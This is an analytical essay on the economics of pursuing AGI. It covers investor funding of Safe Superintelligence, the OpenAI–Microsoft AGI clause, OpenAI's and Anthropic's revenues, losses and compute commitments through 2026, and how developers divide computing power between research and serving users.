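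Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024, before it had a product, reportedly at a valuation of $5 billion. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, had founded the company with two colleagues that June. They announced that its first product would be safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that it would do nothing else until then. They presented this as protection from short-term commercial pressure. By March 2025 the company was worth $30 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal headline cited by AI Now Institute. It raised another $2 billion that spring.

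Early profit cannot explain these investments, because there was none and the founders had promised not to seek any. The sums make sense if investors thought superintelligence would be enormously valuable. If it would be worth $5 trillion to the company, a 0.6% chance of success would justify a $30 billion valuation, ignoring the further shares the company would later have to sell. Investors may simply have been betting on Sutskever, who had helped create much of the technology that OpenAI sells.

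Sutskever has since become less definite about the plan. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that going straight to superintelligence still had the advantage of keeping the company out of day-to-day market competition. But he said the company might change course, because superintelligence might take a long time and because there might be value in having powerful AI out in the world where people could see it. Even on the direct route, he said, the company would release its system gradually. Asked how it would make money, he said it was concentrating on research and the answer would reveal itself, which is close to what Altman had said in 2019.

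His first reason is a concession to the view that early products matter, but he also argued that products use up much of what they bring in. A company with customers has to run its models for them, employ salespeople and engineers, and assign researchers to product features. He thought that once those costs were subtracted, his company's $3 billion left it less far behind its rivals in research than the totals suggested.

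That may be so, but the gap in total spending is very large. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s AI Sales Mostly Come From OpenAI, Disclosures Show* reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, in payments for computing and other services and in shared revenue. That is eight times what Safe Superintelligence had raised in total by the time of the interview, and it went to one supplier. Belief in the eventual payoff was enough to start a company and fund some years of research, but nobody has yet raised tens of billions of dollars a year on that belief alone.

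### AGI as a story for investors

Critics accept that expectations drive the investment but doubt that the companies are on their way to AGI. They see AGI as a story that attracts capital and excuses losses. A company that promises to transform civilisation at some unstated date can lose money for years without breaking its promise, whereas one that promises to automate invoices has to show that its software does so.

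Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the term "deep hype" for promises about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them now. Ordinary hype is tied to a product and fades when the product disappoints. Promoters of a technology with no fixed purpose can also give it a new one after each disappointment. Venture capitalists are used to backing companies with no immediate profit, and in his account they encourage founders to overpromise. He counts AGI's unclear business model among the uncertainties that keep money coming in.

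The promise of general AI attracted money long before OpenAI existed. The AI Now Institute cites the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion of public money in the 1980s on broad advances in AI and missed its goals. The institute argues that the promise of AGI now helps the largest companies in a similar way, by sustaining investment in the data centres that their approach to AI needs.

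Merchant's evidence is mostly about timing. He finds that OpenAI tends to talk about AGI when it needs money or good publicity. It put the term at the centre of its charter in April 2018, soon after Musk left, and used it in the headline announcing Microsoft's investment in 2019. In July 2024 it introduced a five-level scale of progress towards human-level AI, ending with AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. It completed a $6.6 billion funding round that October.

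This is suggestive, but a company that talks about AGI all the time will also talk about it before a funding round. To establish the pattern, Merchant would have to check how often companies talk about AGI when they aren't raising money. He notes that OpenAI did not mention AGI when it announced Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023. That deal was ten times the size of the 2019 one, and by then OpenAI had ChatGPT to show instead.

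How companies spend their money is a better test of whether they are pursuing AGI. A company that talked about AGI only to raise capital would probably spend most of that capital on selling its existing products. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development and $2 billion on running models for users. The research spending alone exceeded OpenAI's total revenue that year, which was reportedly $3.7 billion. Most of the research computing was used for experiments and for models that OpenAI did not release, so much of it was more speculative than finishing a product about to launch. DeepMind also spent about two-thirds of its 2019 budget on staff, many of them among the world's best-paid researchers.

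Later figures are harder to interpret. If OpenAI's revenue in the year to June 2026 was $30 billion and Microsoft took a fifth, then $6 billion of the $24.1 billion was shared revenue and about $18 billion paid for computing and other services. OpenAI has not said how much of that $18 billion was for research and how much was for serving ChatGPT's users. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* reports another $10 billion for the quarter to September, also without a breakdown.

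Heavy spending on research rules out the crudest version of the criticism, that the companies are only pretending to pursue AGI, but it doesn't show that the research will lead to AGI or that the people paying for it think it will. An investor who bought into Safe Superintelligence at a $5 billion valuation had a sixfold gain on paper within six months, and needed only to believe that others would expect the research to succeed. Merchant grants that many of the people involved sincerely fear what AI could do, but argues that the story helps them sell it regardless. If he is right, the story is part of the third view too, since a founder who wants AGI for its own sake still has to persuade someone else to pay for it.

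### The $100 billion clause

Critics often cite the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft as proof that companies pursue AGI for money. Willison (2026) traces its terms from the beginning in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under the original 2019 agreement, Microsoft had no rights to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition is too loose for a contract worth billions.

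In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a firmer test for AGI in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The figure therefore came from the cap on returns, not from a measure of intelligence. It is consistent with a January 2023 memo, which came up at the Musk trial and is described by GeekWire, projecting that Microsoft would get back $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. According to a footnote in the memo, the return would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If the threshold for AGI rose with it, the required profit would have roughly doubled every four years.

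The two companies had opposite interests in the clause. OpenAI could withhold its best technology from Microsoft, its largest partner, by declaring AGI, so it had a reason to declare AGI early as well as a reason to build it. Microsoft would have lost a valuable licence, so it had every reason to prefer a long and profitable period of AI that fell just short of AGI. The $100 billion test protected Microsoft because OpenAI could no longer end its access on the basis of an impressive demonstration. But the test referred to the ability to earn profits, and the companies could have argued for years about whether OpenAI had that ability while it was losing money.

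This counts against the third view as an account of Microsoft. Microsoft paid for most of OpenAI's early growth but accepted a licence that excluded any AGI OpenAI built. It could still collect its capped share of OpenAI's profits from any source. It had also agreed not to use OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

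The companies have since revised the terms twice, announcing the changes in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

| | 2023, as reported | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How AGI is established | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | No longer matters to the payments |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models | End at AGI | Last until 2032, even after AGI | Last until 2032, but are no longer exclusive |
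| OpenAI's payments from its revenue | Terms not public | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue until 2030, up to a total limit |

The October revision gave Microsoft a stake in AGI by letting it use OpenAI's models after AGI and pursue AGI alone or with others. OpenAI still stood to gain if the panel verified AGI early, because it owed Microsoft a share of its revenue until then. If OpenAI's revenue were $100 billion a year and the share were 20%, the figure usually reported, it would pay Microsoft $20 billion for each year before verification. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, which suggests the panel would have had to apply the old profit test or something like it.

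In April, OpenAI and Microsoft made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) cites a person familiar with Microsoft's position, who said the company had given up exclusivity for certainty and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the AGI clause. Microsoft could have wanted this even if it thought AGI was far off, because a dispute over whether OpenAI had reached it would have been expensive. The payments are reportedly capped at $38 billion. At 20% of revenue, OpenAI would reach that cap after earning $190 billion and would keep all its revenue from then on. Under the contract, OpenAI now benefits from selling more, whether or not what it sells is AGI.

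### When products disappoint

Only the third view, that early products are just a way to pay for AGI, implies that spending on AGI should hold up when those products earn less than expected, provided that someone else can pay. On the first view, spending should fall, because the next model would also earn less. On the second, a company would be expected to move its researchers to work on whatever customers will buy.

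OpenAI went through something like this in 2018, when it lost its main donor and had no product. It kept the goal and changed its legal form. More recently, Meta gave away its Llama models, so they brought in little direct revenue, and developers received Llama 4 badly in April 2025. Two months later, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new superintelligence laboratory. That October, it cut about 600 jobs elsewhere in its AI division, including some at FAIR, LeCun's old laboratory. Meta's spending rose after the disappointment, which fits the third view, but Meta directed the money to a group working on the next general model and away from some of the longest-term research.

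Companies without a rich parent have found this harder. Adept, a start-up founded in 2022, wanted to build both general intelligence and an AI agent for office work. In June 2024 it announced that continuing with both would have meant devoting too much attention to raising money. Its investors were unwilling or unable to support it as Alphabet had supported DeepMind. Adept kept the agent, and several of its founders went to Amazon to continue working on AGI, which Amazon could fund from its other businesses.

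A wealthy parent company can also run short of money for research. Uber set up an AI laboratory in 2016, and one of its senior researchers, Jeff Clune, published a proposal in 2019 for algorithms that would themselves produce general AI. In May 2020, with the pandemic keeping passengers at home, Uber closed the laboratory in a round of cuts that eliminated about 3,000 jobs. Its chief executive cited the need to save money and focus on the core business. Alphabet's quarterly revenue also fell that spring, for the first time in its history, but only by 2%, and its subsidiary DeepMind spent more in 2020 than in 2019.

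Conviction probably explains part of the difference between the two laboratories, since Uber had never made general intelligence its purpose, but the parent companies' finances explain at least as much. Even Alphabet cut costs in January 2023, when it eliminated 12,000 jobs and DeepMind closed its Edmonton office, its first outside Britain, though DeepMind's main laboratory kept growing.

These companies all spent far less on AI than OpenAI does now. A parent company with $40 billion of profit can overlook the cost of a $1 billion laboratory, but not one that costs as much as the parent earns. OpenAI has no parent company. Its revenue has also grown every year since ChatGPT appeared, so its investors have not yet had to decide whether to keep funding it without that growth.

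## Whether early systems earn enough to pay for their successors

OpenAI's investors have to judge whether a company that loses money every year is failing or investing, and their answer can depend on which costs they count. The margin on inference is the revenue left after the cost of running the models for customers. A single model makes a profit over its life if this margin, minus the cost of selling the model, exceeds what the company spent developing it. The company makes a profit in a given year only if the models it is selling earn enough to cover its spending on models it hasn't released yet.

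Amodei explained on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in August 2025 how a company can lose money while all its models make a profit. In his simplified example, a company trains a model each year and earns twice the training cost from it the next year. Each model costs ten times as much to train as the one before. The revenue in this table is what remains after the company pays for inference.

| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
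|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $0.1 billion | –$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | –$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | –$8 billion |

In 2026 the model that cost $10 billion would bring in $20 billion. If the company spent $100 billion on its successor, it would lose $80 billion that year. If it spent only $10 billion again, it would make a profit of $10 billion. On this account, the company loses money because it chooses to spend more on each new model, and it can end the losses whenever it stops doing so.

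That is true only while customers pay more for each new model. Suppose the $10 billion model brings in only $2 billion, as its predecessor did, because customers see no reason to pay more for it. It then loses $8 billion, whereas the two earlier models made a combined profit of $1.1 billion. When costs rise tenfold with each model, one failure can lose far more than all the earlier successes earned. The company would be in even worse trouble if it had already signed contracts for the computing power to train a $100 billion model.

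### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

Epoch AI and the newsletter Exponential View tried to do this accounting for a real product in January 2026. OpenAI does not publish the costs of individual models, so the researchers estimated costs from press reports and company statements. They treated GPT-5 and the other models OpenAI sold alongside it as one bundle, and they covered the roughly four months between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and GPT-5.2's in December.

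The GPT-5 bundle brought in an estimated $6 billion and cost an estimated $3 billion to run, leaving OpenAI with a little under half of the revenue after inference. Spending on staff, marketing and administration turned that into a small loss. OpenAI had also spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before it released GPT-5, well above the roughly $3 billion left after inference. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about seven months to cover the research even if OpenAI had had no other costs, and OpenAI replaced it after four.

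The comparison is rough because much of the research in those four months went into things other than GPT-5, and some of what OpenAI learned will have helped with later models. GPT-5 may also have won customers who stayed for its successors. Still, the estimates suggest that OpenAI made money on inference but lost money on GPT-5 overall, unlike in Amodei's example, where every model earns back twice its cost.

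### What the companies have reported

Until autumn 2026, outsiders relied mostly on the run rates that both companies readily announce. Better evidence became available that autumn, when Anthropic had to publish its accounts as it prepared to sell shares to the public. These are the companies' own figures for 2023 to 2025, with the latest available for 2026.

| | OpenAI's run rate | Anthropic's run rate |
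|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | about $0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $6 billion | about $1 billion |
| 2025 | over $20 billion | about $9 billion |
| October 2026 | about $50 billion | $81 billion |

Unnamed sources gave Axios a much higher figure for OpenAI's annualized revenue in September 2026, close to $70 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's own October figure was $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month earlier. The lower figure fits OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, which is an average pace of $40 billion a year. Revenue was growing by about 50% a quarter, so at steady growth the pace would have reached about $49 billion a year by the end of September.

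Anthropic's latest run rate comes from its regulatory filings, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, which adds that it rose by $10 billion in October alone. The company calculates the rate by multiplying its usage fees for the past 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscriptions by 12, so one good month can raise it a lot. The run rate at the end of September, $71 billion, was only about 5% above the average for the quarter. Growth apparently slowed a great deal by late summer before recovering.

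The two companies also count sales differently. According to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic includes everything that customers spend on Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales made through such companies. This difference exaggerates Anthropic's lead but probably doesn't explain all of it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's payments to partners and its marketing together were about 19% of revenue. Subtracting 19% from its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion leaves nearly $14 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion.

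The next table gives revenue and operating results, which are revenue minus the ordinary costs of the business, including research. The last column gives the share of those costs that revenue covered. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* gives Anthropic's results up to June 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the third quarter. OpenAI's 2025 figures come from audited accounts that leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its 2026 figures come from an investor presentation, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) describes from press reports. Its second-quarter revenue is calculated from the loss and the margin.

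| | Revenue | Operating result | Share of costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $0.04 billion | –$0.6 billion | 7% |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.4 billion | –$3.0 billion | 11% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | –$8.1 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | –$0.7 billion | 96% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | –$0.6 billion | 97% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | –$20.9 billion | 38% |
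| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | about $6.7 billion | –$10.1 billion | 40% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | –$10.9 billion | 48% |

OpenAI's 2026 loss figures exclude stock pay, which came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report citing the Wall Street Journal. With stock pay included, revenue covered about 43% of OpenAI's costs. Anthropic's operating results include stock pay. Excluding it and charges for matching employees' charitable donations, Anthropic reports a third-quarter profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. On roughly the same basis, OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue.

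Anthropic's net losses, $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and $104 billion for the first nine months, are much larger than its operating losses, but they are a poor measure of whether AI is profitable. Anthropic had borrowed money that lenders could later exchange for shares, so the value of what it owed them rose with the company's value. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) attributes $94.3 billion of the nine-month loss to changes of this kind, which didn't involve spending on computing or anything else.

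Anthropic's $974 million for April to June 2026 is the only quarterly operating profit that either company has reported. Anthropic made a loss in the third quarter, though it might have made a profit without a $2 billion charge for the donation scheme. The more informative reason for the loss is that it also used $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under long contracts.

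### Can Anthropic's models repay their cost?

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing power to serve customers and at least $5.9 billion on computing power for training, research and its own use of Claude. After paying to serve customers, it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing reduced that to 66 cents, or about $10.8 billion in total.

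Whether $10.8 billion is enough depends on what it cost to develop the models on sale. Anthropic doesn't publish that, but it spent about $7.8 billion on everything in the second half of 2025, excluding a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so its development spending in those six months can't have been higher. The models it sold in the first half of 2026 brought in more than that total. They also drew on earlier research, and Anthropic must have finished some of them after January, but the margin is wide enough to suggest that, unlike GPT-5, they repaid their cost quickly.

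This is close to Amodei's example. Revenue from finished models more than covered past spending, but Anthropic still made an operating loss because it was spending much more on the next ones. In his example, though, losses grow each year, while Anthropic's nearly disappeared because its revenue grew about 14-fold in a year and its spending on computing grew less than fourfold.

That gap may not last. Anthropic buys most of its computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, so in early 2026 it was using capacity it had ordered when it was a much smaller company. Its revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February that a developer makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. The third quarter complicates this, because a company that badly underestimates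 demand may end up renting expensive computers in a hurry. A shortage also keeps serving costs low in a less healthy way, because the company can't spend money serving customers it has no capacity for.

Another objection to the 85% margin is that it leaves out research spending. Most software companies write a product once and sell it for years, so they can reasonably treat development as separate from the cost of sales. But over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, so OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* asks how much research the company needs just to keep the revenue it has. Counting half of research spending as a cost of sales, a share the newsletter calls arbitrary, lowers the first-half margin from 85% to about 55%. Counting all of it would leave about 26%, before partner fees.

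### Contracts for the next decade

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to buy far more computing power than their current sales could pay for. OpenAI's reported commitments exceed $1 trillion. Anthropic has disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. According to *Anthropic’s S-1*, a commentary from the investment newsletter Cabot Wealth, Anthropic's commitments run to 2045, and nearly $450 billion is due by the end of 2030.

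These contracts make Amodei's choice harder to exercise. From early 2027, Anthropic can end its agreement, worth up to $120.5 billion, with SpaceX's AI business on 90 days' notice. It can't end its contracts with Google or Amazon unless they seriously breach them, and it owes them minimum payments whether or not it uses the computers. By contrast, many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could spend less at any time, as Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

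If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its October run rate of $81 billion a year, the company would take in about $340 billion by the end of 2030. It has committed to spend nearly $450 billion, and would also have to pay its staff and partners. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year for the company to recoup what it has promised to spend.

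Anthropic could perhaps survive a complete halt in growth, with some cancelled contracts, but only because it has already raised so much money from investors. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November it raised another $107.3 billion, including $81.3 billion from the largest public share sale ever. If all of that went to the company, it would have nearly $600 billion to spend by the end of 2030 even with no growth in sales. After paying for its commitments, and for partner fees and marketing at the present rate, it would have about $80 billion left for four years of salaries and everything else.

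*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. But analysts at Goldman Sachs, one of the banks that handled the share sale, don't expect its cash flow to be positive over a full year until 2030, as bills for new computing capacity come due. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to burn through $115 billion by the end of 2029. That forecast is old for this industry, and an operating loss is not the same as cash spent, but operating losses of $21 billion in two quarters of 2026 don't suggest that OpenAI needs less.

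The large technology companies are spending more than either OpenAI or Anthropic. After first-quarter results, the Financial Times put the planned 2026 capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $725 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025. If the chips and buildings lasted five years on average, the 2026 purchases would have to earn about $145 billion a year to cover their cost. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $131 billion in October, and they could pass only part of that on to the four companies. The four also use their data centres for advertising, search and ordinary cloud customers, so they don't depend on the two developers for the full $145 billion.

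Large technology companies used to pay for AI mostly from the profits of their older businesses, but by 2026 some were also seeking money from investors. Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and Meta was seeking up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). The Khaleej Times article also describes a worldwide fall in technology shares as investors began to doubt that data centres would produce returns fast enough.

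### How long a lead lasts

The tenfold yearly fall that Altman describes in the price of a given level of ability is near the low end of Epoch AI's 2025 findings, which ranged from ninefold to 900-fold a year depending on the task. Part of that fall doesn't hurt the developer, because the model also becomes cheaper to run. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that the company kept its margins.

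Competition accounts for some of the rest. Anthropic estimates that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) interprets this as a hint of pressure from cheaper rivals. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the company lost about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had. In October, OpenAI released a model for routine work, such as invoice processing, at half the price of two of its other models.

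An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* thinks Anthropic's revenue can keep growing as long as usage rises faster than the price per token (the small unit of text that AI developers charge for) falls. But Anthropic also has to pay for the computing that the extra usage requires, so its profit may still fall.

Open-weight models limit how long a developer can keep its prices well above its costs. Anyone can download and run these models, so many hosting companies can offer the same one and compete on price until they earn little more than their costs. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Customers who are satisfied with that slightly older level of ability don't need to pay a frontier developer's margin.

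Some companies use the answers from a rival's model to improve their own, a practice called distillation. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. According to OnlyCFO, most of them were companies distilling Claude. If so, the roughly $2 billion that Anthropic earned from these customers in nine months came partly from helping competitors catch up. A developer that sells its model's answers has a problem similar to that of Arrow's seller of information, who had to reveal the information in order to sell it.

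All this reduces the profit from any one model, but it can increase the incentive to build another. Suppose a developer earns $1.5 billion a month from a leading model and can make a new one for $5 billion. The table compares what the developer would earn over the next four months with and without the new model.

| | Without a new model | With a new model, after its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers stay and pay $1 billion a month | $4 billion | $1 billion |
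| Rivals have caught up and the old margin is gone | nothing | $1 billion |
| The same, but a new lead lasts only three months | nothing | –$0.5 billion |

A developer with loyal customers should hold off on building a new model, because its profits would replace profits the developer already earns (the replacement effect). Once rivals have caught up, building the new model earns the developer only $1 billion, a quarter of what it could have earned by holding off when its customers were loyal. But holding off would now earn it nothing, so it has a stronger reason to build even though it makes less money. If its lead becomes too short, however, the new model's sales no longer justify building it, and the developer will do so only if it hopes for something more, such as AGI.

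Developers seem to be near the middle row, though the figures aren't conclusive. Over 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models released in the past six months, but revenue wouldn't necessarily have fallen by 80% without them. Customers usually move to the newest model once it is available, and many would have kept using the old one. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) makes the more cautious claim that new models seem key to triggering growth.

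The third quarter of 2026 offers a partial test. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's in practical quality. The drop was large, but customers were still increasing their spending, so the company hadn't lost its margin as completely as the middle row assumes. By his reading, Anthropic also claims in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Any company raising money to build AI has reason to say this, but a company confident of keeping its customers would have less need to.

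A longer lead has also proved temporary. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was nearly three times Anthropic's, but by the following summer Anthropic was ahead, largely because of Claude Code. OpenAI's sales kept growing throughout. Losing first place does a company much less harm in a market that triples every year than in one that has stopped growing, so neither company yet knows how much its position is worth.

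### What customers get for their money

By September 2026, the customers Anthropic already had a year earlier, excluding individual subscribers, were spending about nine times as much as they had then. Usage fees accounted for $24.2 billion of the growth in Anthropic's revenue over the first nine months of the year, and subscriptions for $6.5 billion. Five customers supplied about a quarter of the total.

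It is less clear that the customers are earning more as a result. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings had stayed at 37%. Companies that have only just started using agents would not expect much effect on earnings yet, and some will see one later. But if agents quickly paid for themselves, the share should have risen a little.

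Programming, where AI has sold best, shows the same gap in more detail. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The extra work may still have been valuable, since companies write much of their software for their own use and some of the effort may have gone into fixing existing software.

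The difference matters to developers that charge for usage, which is where most of Anthropic's revenue comes from. If a developer charges by the token, its sales can follow the 180% for a while even if its customers' benefits follow the 30%. Customers will eventually compare what they spend with what they gain. The analyst interviewed by Morningstar expects them to move towards paying for completed tasks. That would tie a developer's revenue to results, so it would earn more from a more reliable model and might earn less from one that only writes more.

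The evidence is thinner outside programming. Anthropic presents knowledge workers' output, which it values at more than $40 trillion a year, as an opportunity. Cabot Wealth's review of the customer stories in the prospectus found impressive results in software, cybersecurity and the life sciences, and unimpressive ones elsewhere. Companies choose such stories to make a good impression, so weak ones suggest that better ones were hard to find. But the stories describe the AI of 2025 and early 2026, and programming tools also had unimpressive results two or three years before they became a large business.

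### Customers or investors?

By late 2026, revenue from AI was paying for much of the research, but no independent frontier developer was funding itself from retained profit. Anthropic has come closest. Its revenue covered 30% of its costs from 2023 to 2025 and 96% in the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion by the time of its prospectus and still had $131 billion of it. This reserve presumably helped Anthropic persuade Google, Amazon and Broadcom to sign contracts that its sales alone could not support. Its only quarterly operating profit, $974 million, is about 0.1% of those commitments.

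OpenAI depends on investors more directly. In November it raised $11 billion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. The $11 billion almost exactly matches the company's adjusted operating loss for one quarter.

Some of this outside capital comes from companies that will get part of it back as sales. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and AMD, which all sell chips or computing power to Anthropic, were among the buyers in a $26 billion private sale of its shares that accompanied the public one. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. A supplier may accept a lower return than an ordinary investor would, so its investment is weaker evidence that it expects the developer to become profitable.

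In the decision rule, the operating loss is roughly what the general programme costs beyond what its products earn. We assume that AGI would be worth $500 billion to either company and ignore what it could make from the best narrow product. To justify a year of losses at the third-quarter rate, OpenAI's managers would have to believe that the year's work adds nearly nine percentage points to their chance of winning, while Anthropic's would need it to add only about half a point. Near-term profit has therefore removed most of the need for faith in AGI at Anthropic and much less of it at OpenAI.

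In both cases, investors are still paying for expected future profits. Anthropic's share sale valued it at about $1.4 trillion, nearly 140 times its annualized third-quarter adjusted profit. Early products helped create those expectations, because very large forecasts can sound reasonable when a company's sales grow 14-fold in a year. But the forecasts need not involve AGI. If Anthropic collected 1% of the $40 trillion it attributes to knowledge work, it would have $400 billion a year in revenue, enough to pay for its contracts even if its general-purpose model fell well short of human ability.

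## Whether work on products advances general ability

A company might earn $400 billion a year from knowledge work and be no nearer to AGI. Whether it gets nearer depends on what its researchers learn while they improve the product. If the changes that win customers also make the model more general, profit funds progress towards AGI even if the managers never think about it. But those changes may only make the model better at the jobs customers pay for, in which case profit only funds better products.

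In the earlier example of the decision rule, the general programme had to raise the company's chance of winning by 2.2 percentage points to be justified, or by 1 point if its own products brought in $6 billion of profit. But if the company can earn that $6 billion, after costs, only by moving its researchers to work unrelated to AGI, the programme has to raise the chance by 3.2 points.

### How developers divide their computing power

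Computing power is a frontier developer's largest cost, so how a company divides it gives some idea of what its researchers are doing. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. It then added research to training, because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between them. The documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last months of the year were forecasts.

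Later figures exist for three other developers. Epoch AI also estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from press reports, and calls this estimate somewhat speculative. Tom's Hardware calculated figures for early 2026 from Anthropic's prospectus. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, published theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| | Research and training | Serving users | Research per $1 of serving |
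|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.80 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.50 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | at least $2.50 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $3.70 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $20 |

All four companies spent more on research than on serving customers. Serving customers also did not displace research at Anthropic as its business grew. It took at most 44% of the company's computing power in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. The only figures for OpenAI in 2025 are broader and include salaries. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development and $7.5 billion on cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running models. OpenAI also spent nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing,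 according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026).

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about two-thirds of its computing capacity for research, training and its own use of Claude, even though capacity was short and it could have served more customers at its 85% margin. Managers who cared only about that half-year's income would have moved some of that capacity to customers.

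However, managers who cared about the next year's income might have done what Anthropic did. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Any company whose products become outdated in six months has to spend heavily on the next ones, whether or not it wants AGI.

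Research budgets don't settle whether product work advances general ability either. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs that produced released models took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Much of the rest probably paid for exploration, but that can include looking for ways to make a customer-service model cheaper as well as ways to advance general ability.

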